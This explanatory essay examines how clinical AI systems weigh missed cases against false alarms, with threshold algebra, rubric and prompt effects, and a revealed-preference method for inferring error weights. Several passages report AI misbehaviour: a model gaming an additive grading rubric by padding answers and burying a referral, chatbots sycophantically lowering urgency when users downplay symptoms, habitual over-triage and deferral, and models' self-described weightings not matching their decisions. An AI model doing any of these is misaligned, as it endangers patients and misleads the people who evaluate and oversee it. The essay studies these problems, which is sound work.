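# How clinical AI weighs missed cases against false alarms, compared with what clinicians, patients and health organisations prefer

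## Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

Clinical AI is software that estimates a patient's risk or recommends what to do next. It includes symptom chatbots, programs that read scans, and risk scores that run inside hospital records. Such a system can fail to give a warning for a patient who has the condition (a false negative, or missed case) or give one for a patient who does not (a false positive, or false alarm). Making the system warn more readily, without improving its information, reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, so every system strikes some balance between the two. The right balance depends on how bad each error is, and patients, clinicians and hospitals can reasonably disagree about that.

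A caller to a medical advice line might have symptoms that give a 12% chance of needing emergency care. Of 100 such callers, 12 need to go to hospital and 88 do not. Sending them all produces 88 false alarms, and keeping them all at home produces 12 misses. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the 12 misses are as bad as 120 false alarms, more than the 88, so the callers should go. If a miss is only five times as bad, the 12 misses are as bad as 60 false alarms, so the callers should stay at home, even though their chance of needing emergency care is the same.

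The decision therefore depends on the probability of an emergency and on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm. The probability is an estimate that later events can show to be poor. Weighing the two errors requires a judgement about consequences, which diagnostic skill cannot supply. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that two clinicians who agree on the chance of an emergency may still recommend different things. It adds that hospital protocols for stroke and sepsis are already designed to accept false alarms in order to avoid misses.

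The general rule takes three lines of algebra. Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Keeping the caller at home costs p × C_FN on average, and sending the caller in costs (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It depends only on the ratio r = C_FN / C_FP and equals 1/(1 + r).

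| Cost ratio (miss : false alarm) | Action threshold | Caller at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | 91% | stays at home |
| 1:1 | 50% | stays at home |
| 5:1 | 17% | stays at home |
| 10:1 | 9% | goes to hospital |
| 20:1 | 5% | goes to hospital |
| 100:1 | 1% | goes to hospital |

For this caller, the answer changes when a missed case is given about 7.3 times the weight of a false alarm (88/12). Ratios of that order occur in working models. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* (2026) uses a threshold that sets the harm of a false alarm at about one eleventh of the benefit of a correct one.

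A full account of expected cost, such as the one in Smits (2010), *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, assigns a value to all four outcomes, including the two correct ones. The cost of each error is then the difference in value between that error and the correct result for the same patient. For a miss, this is the difference between missing a patient's disease and catching it, so the cost is small if catching the disease would change little, even when the disease is grave.

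### The treatment threshold

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer had reached the same formula in 1975, for a doctor who must decide whether to treat before the diagnosis is certain. Their model rests on some simplifying assumptions, which Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi (1999), in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list: the patient has one illness or none, an effective treatment exists, and its benefit and its cost are both finite. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the derivation. Call the value of treating a sick patient U1, of treating a healthy one U2, of leaving a sick patient untreated U3 and of leaving a healthy one untreated U4. Treatment is then worth pU1 + (1 − p)U2 on average, and no treatment is worth pU3 + (1 − p)U4. The net benefit of treating the sick is B = U1 − U3, and the net harm of treating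 the healthy is H = U4 − U2. The two options are equally good at

p = H / (H + B)

This is the action threshold again, with C_FP in place of H and C_FN in place of B. Pauker and Kassirer derive H and B from what a treatment does to the patient who receives it, whereas a cost ratio usually starts from the errors. People who set the ratio by asking how terrible it would be to miss a disease can forget to ask whether treatment works. The error costs can also include effects beyond the patient, such as the bed that an unnecessary admission takes from someone else.

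Deriving the threshold from the treatment's effects also shows where a patient's values enter. Suppose an untreated disease leads to a bad outcome in 25% of those who have it, and a drug removes 80% of that risk, or 20 percentage points, but seriously harms 2% of those who take it. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold as the harm divided by the risk removed, which here is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. A patient who considers the drug's harm twice as bad as the disease's outcome has a threshold of 20%.

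The same paper shows that the classic formula fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in a patient who has already had one. The formula then counts the event twice, once in the probability and once in the harm of going untreated. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by assuming the patient is predisposed to the event and setting a threshold on the risk of the event itself. For the same drug, that threshold is 0.02/0.80, or 2.5%. A designer who used the 10% threshold in a model that predicts second clots would leave every patient with a risk between 2.5% and 10% untreated, though all of them stood to gain from treatment.

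Doctors have made little use of the threshold model, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones they act on. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute part of that gap to misapplication of the model and another part to neglect of patients' values. They also note that people often do not choose as expected-utility theory prescribes, so the formula is a standard for judging decisions but a poor description of how people make them.

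### Operating points and curves

Comparing systems requires counting their errors over many patients. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients a system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, gives an invented example with 200 sick patients and 1,000 healthy ones. Test A flags 140 of the sick (70% sensitivity) and 100 of the healthy (a 10% false-alarm rate). Test B flags 80 of the sick (40%) and 40 of the healthy (4%). Each test makes 160 errors and is right about 87% of all patients, so the two are equally good if a missed case counts the same as a false alarm. If a missed case counts as much as ten false alarms, test A's errors are equivalent to 700 false alarms and test B's to 1,240. Overall accuracy cannot show this difference because it gives both kinds of error equal weight.

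Most tests give a graded result, and someone has to pick the cut-off. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the choice with mammography. If radiologists act whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. With a 2% threshold, they might catch 95 and falsely alarm 50. Each pair of rates is an operating point. For a given set of estimates, plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection).

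The area under that curve, the AUROC, measures how well the estimates rank patients. A radiologist with an AUROC of 0.75, shown one mammogram with cancer and one without, picks the one with cancer 75% of the time. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The figure depends on the patients in the sample, since advanced disease can be easier to spot than early disease, and it doesn't show where on the curve a system operates. In one experiment that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists read mammograms unaided and then, months later, with a checklist and a computed probability of cancer. Their AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.87. A clinic could use that gain to find 13 more of every 100 cancers while keeping the false-alarm rate at 20%, or to cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8% while finding the same number of cancers.

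Which point is best? Lower the threshold slightly and the system catches a few more of the sick while flagging a few more of the healthy. The slope of the curve is the rate of exchange between them. Lowering the threshold keeps paying until the slope has fallen to

slope = (1 − π)/π × C_FP/C_FN

where π is the prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. The result dates from signal detection work of 1954, and Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, carry it over to language models.

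When a condition is rare, nearly everyone the system assesses is healthy, so even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms for each case found. The best point then moves down the curve, towards fewer alarms, both true and false. The National Research Council's *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (2005) gives the example of a slow-growing cancer for which a miss shortens life by half a year and a false alarm by a twentieth of a year, a ratio of 10:1. At a prevalence of 10%, the best point on the example's curve has a slope of 0.90, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 17%. At a prevalence of 1%, the best slope is 9.9, the sensitivity falls to 42% and the false-alarm rate falls to 1%.

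At 1% prevalence, the strict setting is the best of the three options, even though it misses 58 of every 100 cancers. Among 10,000 people, it also raises 99 false alarms, so if each miss counts as ten false alarms, the total is equivalent to 679 false alarms. The setting that suited the 10% population would miss 20 cancers and raise 1,683 false alarms, for a total of 1,883. Screening nobody would miss all 100 cancers, for a total of 1,000.

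The action threshold is 1/11 in both populations, but a person from the low-prevalence group starts with a probability further below it and so needs a stronger test result to reach it. A system that outputs correct probabilities can therefore use the same threshold wherever it runs, whereas a cut-off on a raw score has to change with prevalence.

The 10:1 rule needs correct probabilities, which are hard to achieve. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of death should die. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, stresses that a model can rank patients perfectly and still give probabilities that are all too high or too low. If only 6 in 100 callers rated at 12% turned out to have an emergency, the 10:1 rule would send them in when they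 should stay at home. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested for triage ranked cases well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

The best cut-off in real data can also differ from the formula's when few true cases have scores in that range. In *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, the cost-minimising thresholds for one model were 0.48 at 1:1 and 0.34 at 2:1, close to the textbook 0.50 and 0.33. At 10:1 the best threshold was 0.02, against a textbook 0.09. But lowering the threshold from 0.14 to 0.02 raised sensitivity only from 99.8% to 100%, so hardly any true cases lay between those values and the exact figure means little.

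### What a single ratio leaves out

A single cost ratio gives every missed case the same weight. Suppose the caller's 12% chance of an emergency consists of a 2% chance of something often fatal and a 10% chance of something painful but rarely dangerous. Suppose also that missing the first is as bad as 40 false alarms, and missing the second is as bad as 3. The expected harm of staying at home is then 0.02 × 40 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.1, against 0.88 for going in, so the caller should go in. If the whole 12% were the milder condition, the expected harm of staying at home would be only 0.36, and the caller should stay there. A system that outputs only "12% chance of emergency" gives both callers the same answer, even though they should act differently.

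Some false alarms are also worse than others. An unnecessary referral does more harm when the emergency department is full. Swets and colleagues note that the threshold for following up a suspicious mammogram may have become more lenient in practice because needle biopsy made follow-up less unpleasant.

Delay is harder to fit into a two-error framework because under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, comes in degrees. When ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot, under-triaged life-threatening test cases in a 2026 study, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. For a patient in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, that could be as bad as no advice at all. For many other conditions a day's wait does little harm, but yes-or-no scoring counts it as the same miss. One remedy, as Swets and colleagues suggest, is to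 grade the actions and set several thresholds at once, each with its own ratio. Setting the threshold between "now" and "tomorrow" would then mean weighing a day's delay for patients who need immediate care against an emergency visit for those who could have waited.

A doctor or model can also defer the decision. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer replaced their single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats at once above the upper one. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues similarly allow a language model to decline to diagnose, and they give this deferral a separate penalty.

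Suppose that passing the call to a nurse counts as half as bad as a false alarm. At 10:1, the expected loss is 1.2 for staying at home, 0.88 for going in and 0.5 for the nurse. At 5:1, the figures are 0.6, 0.88 and 0.5. The nurse is the best choice at both ratios, so two people who disagreed about whether the caller should go to hospital can agree on the next step. This calculation makes deferral look somewhat better than it is, because it assigns the same loss to sick and healthy callers when only the sick lose by waiting. A ratio is still needed to decide which calls the nurse should take: those with a 5% to 50% chance of illness at 10:1, but only those with a 10% to 50% chance at 5:1.

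No single ratio is right everywhere. A remote clinic may want a different one from an overcrowded city hospital, and a worried parent may want a different one from the insurer who pays for the visit. Any system that gives advice applies some ratio, even if nobody chose it. A system's default error weighting is the ratio implied by its advice when nobody has specified one. What is that weighting in the systems people now use, and who would agree with it?

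## Where a system's default weighting comes from

Developers seldom write down how much worse they consider a missed case than a false alarm, but their ordinary technical choices set a ratio between the two anyway. In a conventional classifier, which turns a patient's data into a risk score, anyone who knows the rule used to set the cut-off can calculate that ratio. A chatbot that answers in sentences has no such cut-off, so the origin of its default weighting is harder to trace.

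### Cut-offs in conventional classifiers

Much software flags a patient when the score passes 0.5, which weighs a missed case and a false alarm equally (1:1). That ratio holds only if the model is well calibrated. If only 10% of patients who score 0.5 have the condition, the cut-off acts at a 10% risk, which treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm (9:1). *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the balance of errors can change while the cut-off stays at 0.5. The researchers tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a list of options, at 135 points in patient cases. At 37 of these points, the right step was to ask for more information. When asking was one of four options, Jev gave it a probability of 0.5 or more at 1 of those 37 points and at 1 of the other 98. When the researchers instead asked a separate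 yes-or-no question about whether the information was sufficient, the same cut-off caught 36 of the 37 and raised 54 false alarms. The results differ partly because four options have to share the probability, so a single option seldom reaches 0.5.

Choosing the model or cut-off with the highest accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms 1:1, since accuracy counts both errors equally. For a rare condition, this can make a useless system look best. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a program that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 99.8%, while one that catches every case but raises a false alarm for 1% of healthy people has an accuracy of 99.0%.

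Many clinical researchers instead pick the cut-off with the highest Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where specificity is the share of healthy patients the test does not flag. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats missed cases and false alarms as equally undesirable. Smits shows that this is true only when half the population has the condition.

Take N people with prevalence π, so that πN are sick and (1 − π)N are healthy. Each missed case lowers sensitivity by 1/(πN), and each false alarm lowers specificity by 1/((1 − π)N). The implied cost ratio is the first divided by the second:

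r = (1 − π)/π

When fewer people are sick, each missed case lowers Youden's index more, because it is a larger share of the sick group. The index weights a miss r = (1 − π)/π times as heavily as a false alarm, where π is the prevalence, so the action threshold, 1/(1 + r), equals π. With calibrated probabilities, maximising the index therefore means flagging everyone whose risk is above the population average.

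| Prevalence | Ratio implied by accuracy, or by a calibrated 0.5 cut-off | Ratio implied by Youden's index |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1:1 | 1:3 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| 25% | 1:1 | 3:1 |
| 10% | 1:1 | 9:1 |
| 1% | 1:1 | 99:1 |
| 0.2% | 1:1 | 499:1 |

Two teams that follow the same convention can therefore build very different values into their tests. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who weighs a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men, yet the index does this. He accepts that changing the weighting with prevalence sometimes suits a health system. In a low-prevalence screening programme, a positive result may lead only to a doctor's visit, while in a high-prevalence clinic it may lead to an invasive procedure. But that match would be a coincidence, because the formula doesn't account for what happens after a positive result.

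Other indices also leave out the consequences of missed cases and false alarms. One is the Index of Union, which *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review of such rules, describes as picking the cut-off where sensitivity and specificity are both closest to the AUROC. The review treats weighing the consequences as a separate method, for situations where someone knows them.

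A hospital that buys a risk score often gets the vendor's cut-off with it. Even if the score separates sick from healthy patients equally well at the new site, a different prevalence there changes how much worse than a false alarm the cut-off treats a miss. Rearranging the slope rule for the best operating point gives this ratio as r = (1 − π)/π ÷ slope, where π is the prevalence and the slope is that of the ROC curve at the cut-off. In the slow-growing cancer example, the cut-off that suited a 10:1 ratio at 10% prevalence lay where the slope was 0.90. At 1% prevalence, the same cut-off is best only for someone who considers a miss 110 times as bad as a false alarm (99/0.90).

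Error rates can also change on new cases. You et al. chose cut-offs that kept false alarms at or below 10% on one set of cases, but the false-alarm rates were 15% and 16% on new cases from the same benchmark.

### Training text and human ratings

A developer trains a language model to predict a large body of text, then adjusts it using judgements of its answers, and deploys it with written instructions that users do not see. Any of these stages could affect how readily the model advises people to go to hospital.

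The effect of training text on a system's default weighting is only conjecture. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's chatbot did worst with true emergencies and trivial complaints, the two ends of the scale. A peer reviewer suggested that this reflected the distribution of the training data. The paper offers this as a possible explanation, adding that clinical extremes may be rare in the text, but does not test it. Even if the explanation is right, it accounts for a pull towards the middle of the scale, which produces both misses and false alarms, and not for why a model would lean towards one of them.

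Tuning on human ratings has a clearer mechanism. Raters pick the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like the ones they picked. Nobody asks raters how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case, but if they tend to favour cautious answers, or reassuring ones, the model will too. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times, and that this work shaped how urgently the system encourages people to see a clinician. A later OpenAI statement, *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, adds that physicians point out where an answer should more directly encourage someone to seek care. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* lists fewer missed red flags and fewer failures to refer among the improvements, but doesn't mention needless referrals.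 That omission is only weak evidence of pressure towards caution, because the article is a news summary.

*I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, by Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, found that models clinicians often preferred could still fail on safety at substantial rates. The study analysed 18,685 choices made by 736 clinicians about 13 models on MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also score each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for unsafe or misleading content.

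The team's enlarged analysis, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), covers 26,804 choices. The most preferred model received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, against 7.2% for the second most preferred. The models did not all respond to the same cases, so some of that gap may come from harder questions.

A fairer test compares each clinician's choice with the same clinician's scores, which the team could do for about 5,200 comparisons. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as less safe in only 4.0% of them. In another 42%, the two answers tied on safety, so something else decided the vote. Nearly half of the votes therefore did not favour a safer answer.

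Elhassan and colleagues also measured how well different features of the answers predicted the votes, on a scale where zero means no explanatory power. Harmlessness and accuracy scored 0.55, length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59, and all the features together scored 0.73. The first two groups overlap so much that the small difference between their scores means little. More importantly, whether an answer refused to help or urged the patient to get care had almost no explanatory power (0.0002), partly because few answers did either.

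A developer who tuned a model on these votes would therefore reward accuracy, but also length and polish. The votes would have almost no direct effect on how readily the model sends patients to hospital, so that readiness could shift as a side effect of other changes. This is an inference, since the team did not train a model on the votes. For ranking models, they propose reversing a vote when the clinician scored the rejected answer as safer or more accurate. By their figures, this would change at most about 6% of votes and none of the ties.

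Safety scores are also an unreliable target for tuning. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that clinicians on MOOVE agreed only weakly about safety, with a kappa of 0.31 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). And a harmlessness score does not distinguish the harm of a missed emergency from that of a needless alarm.

Training on ratings from ordinary users might make a system miss more cases. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran about 5,000 simulated turns of conversation with triage chatbots. The chatbots often judged the urgency correctly at first, then lowered it when the user played down the symptoms without giving any new clinical facts. The paper connects this with sycophancy, the tendency of models tuned on human ratings to agree with the user. That explanation remains a conjecture because the study did not compare models with and without that tuning.

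Experimental evidence suggests that preference tuning can shift a related trade-off, between missing harmful requests and wrongly refusing legitimate questions. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* tuned four models to recognise harmful requests. Safety metrics improved by up to 42%, with trade-offs against wrongful refusals.

### Grading rubrics

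Developers also score answers against written checklists, which can have their own weighting. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that every criterion adds or subtracts a set number of points, and that some criteria concern whether the answer escalates appropriately.

HealthBench tests for false alarms as well as missed cases. In its emergency-referral theme, You et al. counted 139 conversations that physicians had judged to be emergencies, 134 they had judged not to be, and 180 where the answer depended on missing facts. In those 180, a good answer either asks for the facts or explains when the person should go to hospital. Across all three groups, a model that sent everyone to hospital would match the physicians in 31% of conversations, and one that sent nobody would match them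 in 30%, so the mix of cases favours neither approach.

HealthBench's points could still penalise one error more than the other, and *GAPS* (2025) criticises the benchmark for giving no transparent rationale for them. Emergencies are also much rarer among ordinary users than in this theme. If a developer tuned a chatbot on a similar mix of cases with equal penalties for both errors, and its operating point then did not change, the chatbot would in effect be weighted heavily against misses in ordinary use, much as when a vendor's cut-off is moved to a low-prevalence clinic.

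Later rubrics differ in what they penalise. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) draws on HealthBench's emergency theme, but its escalation scale runs from missing an obvious emergency to escalating clearly, so that scale does not penalise needless alarms. The rubric also adds a safety flag that good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. *TeleMedBench* (2026) marks down advice such as "if it doesn't get better, then go" when the patient needs to be seen in person.

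*Authority-Preserving Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Assistants* (2026) publishes the weights in its scoring rule. The penalty for advising one level too little for a patient at the highest risk level is 4.6 to 9.0 units, depending on the setting, while the penalty for advising one level too much is 0.71 to 3.45. The rule therefore penalises a miss at the highest risk level somewhere between 1.3 and 13 times as heavily as a false alarm. For patients two levels lower, the penalty for advising one level too little is only 1.1 to 2.3 units, so the rule can penalise a false alarm more than a miss.

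A rubric changes a model's behaviour only if developers train or select models with it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to maximise a weighted sum of points on medical checklists. The model's HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, which ask whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user. After training, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that prompt, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

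The experiments best support additive scoring as the cause. When points simply add up, a model can make up for a missing referral with easy items such as a reminder to drink water. The experimenters checked this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points, and naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3. Such a reward barely penalises missed recommendations or needless tests, so the advice drifts towards whatever earns points easily.

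Shortening the answers did not help. The physicians' score rose to 36.8 when the criteria were grouped so that a model earned credit only for meeting every criterion in a group, and conditions were added that cancelled a group's credit. That was still well below the untrained model's score. Although an AI judge did the scoring and the experiment did not estimate a cost ratio, it is the most direct evidence that rubric training can damage triage advice.

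Gringras, who introduces a benchmark called IatroBench, argues that the major safety benchmarks, and the AI judges used in training, count harm from what a model says but not from what it leaves out, such as an instruction to go to hospital. If he is right, developers could lower their models' measured harm while the models missed more emergencies.

### Hidden instructions and reasoning effort

Most chatbots run with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator writes and the user does not see. OpenAI has not disclosed the prompt behind ChatGPT Health, so its contribution to the missed emergencies is unknown. *MAM-AI* (2026) provides an open example from an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its designers wanted fewer answers that merely told staff to refer the patient. Under their prompt, referral complements management and is "not a substitute for it", but any red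 flag still requires urgent escalation. The paper reports the change in how often the assistant deflected questions as one of its main results.

Experiments confirm that instructions affect triage results. *ALLMTS* (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on 50 triage scenarios under three set-ups. Under-triage rates were 10%, 18% and 2%, and over-triage rates were 20%, 24% and 0%, respectively. The set-ups also used different urgency scales, so the wording of the instructions may not explain all of the difference. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), adding a clinician-style instruction changed accuracy by several points, raising it in some cases and lowering it in others.

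But a system's bias toward false alarms or missed cases doesn't necessarily come from its prompt. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave the chatbots one prompt that framed the task as triage and another that left triage out. The chatbots over-triaged with both prompts.

The last candidate is reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Yamin and colleagues tested six models at three settings each, with no cost ratio in the prompt. The implied ratio varied between models and shifted with the setting within a model. This is good evidence that the setting has an effect, though the cause is unknown. An operator who lowers the effort to save money may also change how many emergencies the chatbot misses.

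## Inferring a model's error weights from its decisions

Researchers can estimate a chatbot's default weighting by comparing the risks it states with the actions it recommends. If it recommends hospital when it estimates a patient's risk at 10%, it behaves as though a missed case were much worse than a false alarm. Economists call this a revealed preference because they infer it from what people choose instead of asking them. Yamin and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for language models in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, published in May 2026.

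### The procedure

The procedure needs no access to a model's inner workings, only a way to send it questions.

1. Describe a patient and ask the model for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The question doesn't mention costs or actions.
2. In a separate conversation, so that the first answer cannot influence the second, describe the same patient and ask for a decision. The model says whether it can decide at all, and then which diagnosis it would give if it had to. If it says it cannot decide, that counts as a deferral.
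3. Repeat this for many patients.
4. Write down the average cost of each action for a patient with stated probability p, leaving the costs themselves unknown. Diagnosing the condition costs (1 − p) × C_FP, ruling it out costs p × C_FN, and deferring costs a fixed amount, C_D.
5. Search for the three costs that make the model's actual decisions most probable.
6. Divide by C_FP and report the two ratios, C_FN/C_FP and C_D/C_FP.

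A perfectly rational model would always take the cheapest action. Real models don't, so step 5 needs a rule that allows for inconsistency. Yamin and colleagues use the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice in economics, which gives action a the probability

Pr(a) = exp(−L_a/β) / Σ exp(−L_b/β)

Here L_a is the average loss from action a, the sum runs over all three actions, and β sets how random the model's choices are. When β is small, the model nearly always takes the action with the lowest average loss, and when β is very large, it picks almost at random. The search in step 5 is a maximum-likelihood fit, in which a computer tries different error weights to find those that give the model's decisions the highest joint probability under the formula.

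When there are only two actions, such as referring a patient or not, the formula becomes an ordinary logistic regression:

log-odds of referral = ((C_FP + C_FN) × p − C_FP) / β

The log-odds of referral are zero, so the model refers half the time, when p equals the action threshold, C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN). An analyst can fit a logistic curve to a model's referral decisions, find the stated probability at which it refers half the time, and use that to calculate how heavily the model weighs a missed case relative to a false alarm. A model that refers whenever its own estimate exceeds 15% implicitly gives a missed case about 5.7 times the weight of a false alarm (0.85/0.15). Yamin and colleagues used this two-action version in their triage study.

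When the model can defer, there are again two thresholds. It should rule out the condition when p is below C_D/C_FN, diagnose it when p is above 1 − C_D/C_FP, and defer in between.

This method doesn't require the patients' true diagnoses, because it compares a model's decisions only with the model's own probabilities. Cases that doctors disagree on are therefore as useful as clear ones.

### Why probabilities are needed, and why only ratios come out

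A model's decisions alone are not enough to infer its error ratio, the weight it gives a missed case relative to a false alarm. Suppose a model refers a patient with chest pain. If it estimated a 60% risk of an emergency, the referral fits any ratio above 0.67:1, so the model might even give false alarms more weight than misses. If it estimated a 2% risk, the referral fits only ratios above 49:1. Without that estimate, an observer can't tell whether the model referred the patient because it gives misses much more weight or because it estimated a high risk.

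The absolute size of the error weights cannot be recovered, even with the probabilities. Multiplying all the weights and β by ten leaves every L/β in the formula unchanged, so the model's choices would be the same. Yamin and colleagues therefore fix β at 1, so the size of the fitted weights measures how closely the model keeps to its threshold. With weights of 1 for a false alarm and 5.7 for a miss, the formula predicts that the model refers 73% of patients with a stated risk of 30% and 34% of those with a stated risk of 5%. With weights of 10 and 57, it predicts over 99.9% and about 0.1%. Both sets of weights give a threshold of 15%. The larger weights mean that the model's decisions are more predictable, not necessarily that it treats either error as more serious.

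### Stated risk and real risk

The implied ratio is calculated from the model's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for patients whose real risk is 15%, and refers everyone with a predicted risk above 30%. Its implied ratio is 0.70/0.30, or 2.3. But if real risk rises with predicted risk, it refers the patients whose real risk is above 15%, and an accurate model with a ratio of 5.7 would refer the same people.

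The 2.3 answers the question of how the model weighs errors, given what it takes the risks to be. The 5.7 answers the question of what weighting its patients in effect receive. A hospital that wants to know whether the system fits its own policy needs the second figure, and has to collect real outcomes to get it. An engineer who plans to correct the model's probabilities also needs the first. If the model learned the true risks and kept its 2.3 weighting, it would stop referring patients with a real risk between 15% and 30%, so better probabilities would lead to more missed cases. (In practice the weighting may not stay put, since giving models the true probability also changed their implied costs.)

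The two figures will often differ, given the poor calibration seen in the triage study.

### What the procedure found in four models

Yamin and colleagues tried the procedure on four diagnostic questions. Two used real data, with heart records from Columbia University Medical Center for structural heart disease and a US government health survey for diabetes or prediabetes. The other two concerned fever and colic in children and used probability networks that clinicians had specified. The models received each case as a short list of findings, such as an age group and an abnormality on a heart trace, which is much tidier than what a person would type into a chatbot. The models tested were DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at both high and minimal reasoning effort.

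To judge how well the inferred error weights describe a model, the team calculated a consistency score. This is the percentage of cases in which the model chose the decision with the lowest expected weighted error, given the model's stated probability and a particular set of weights. They also asked each model what the weights should be, both in general and for a specific patient, and scored its decisions against those answers.

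| Model | Inferred costs | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, specific patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

The inferred error weights match between three-fifths and four-fifths of decisions. Picking one of the three actions at random would match a third, so the models' decisions do follow some pattern. However, the team fitted the weights to the same decisions used to score them, which gives the weights an advantage. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, calculate a similar score using penalties they wrote into the prompt. On a very hard exam with heavy penalties for wrong answers, ten models made the best choice given their stated confidence only 12% to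 62% of the time.

#### Models that nearly always defer

A model can also get a high score because it defers on almost every patient, as the models did in some settings. The inferred cost of deferral is then close to zero, and costs that always favour deferral match nearly all of the model's decisions. Those decisions contain almost no information about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm.

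Suppose a model states risks between 5% and 60% for a group of patients and defers on all of them. If it treats deferring as one hundredth as bad as a false alarm, it would defer on all these patients as long as it treats a miss as more than one fifth as bad as a false alarm. We therefore cannot tell from these deferrals whether the model is reckless or extremely cautious about missed cases.

GPT-5 with minimal effort scored 98.6% on diabetes with its inferred costs and 0% with its self-reported ones. This pattern would arise if the model deferred in nearly every case but its self-reported costs never made deferral the best choice. Without diabetes, the model's average score falls from 82% to 77%.

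In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty outside medicine. They compared how 24 language models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. When the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation between the two rankings fell to around zero or below.

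One remedy is to ignore deferrals and fit the error ratio only to the diagnoses the model gives when it has to choose, which the decision prompt already asks for. But the prompt asks whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. A model that took this word literally would say yes whenever it put the probability above 50%, and so get a ratio of 1:1, whatever it would do for a real patient. The same wording affects the published ratios. The triage study is less affected because it asked for a recommendation about care.

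#### What models say about their own weighting

For all four models, the stated weight on missed cases was higher than the weight their decisions implied. The same was true of the weight on deferral for both versions of GPT-5. Describing the specific patient sometimes raised the score and sometimes lowered it. DeepSeek-R1's score, for example, fell from 41% to 32%.

A developer or regulator therefore shouldn't rely on a model's own description of how it weighs errors. It is less clear that the models misdescribed themselves, because the self-report prompt asks what the costs "should be" in a decision-support system, not how the model itself weighs them. A person could sincerely recommend a weighting that they don't follow. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares what language models say they value with what they choose, notes that people's stated preferences also tend to reflect ideals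 or socially desirable answers.

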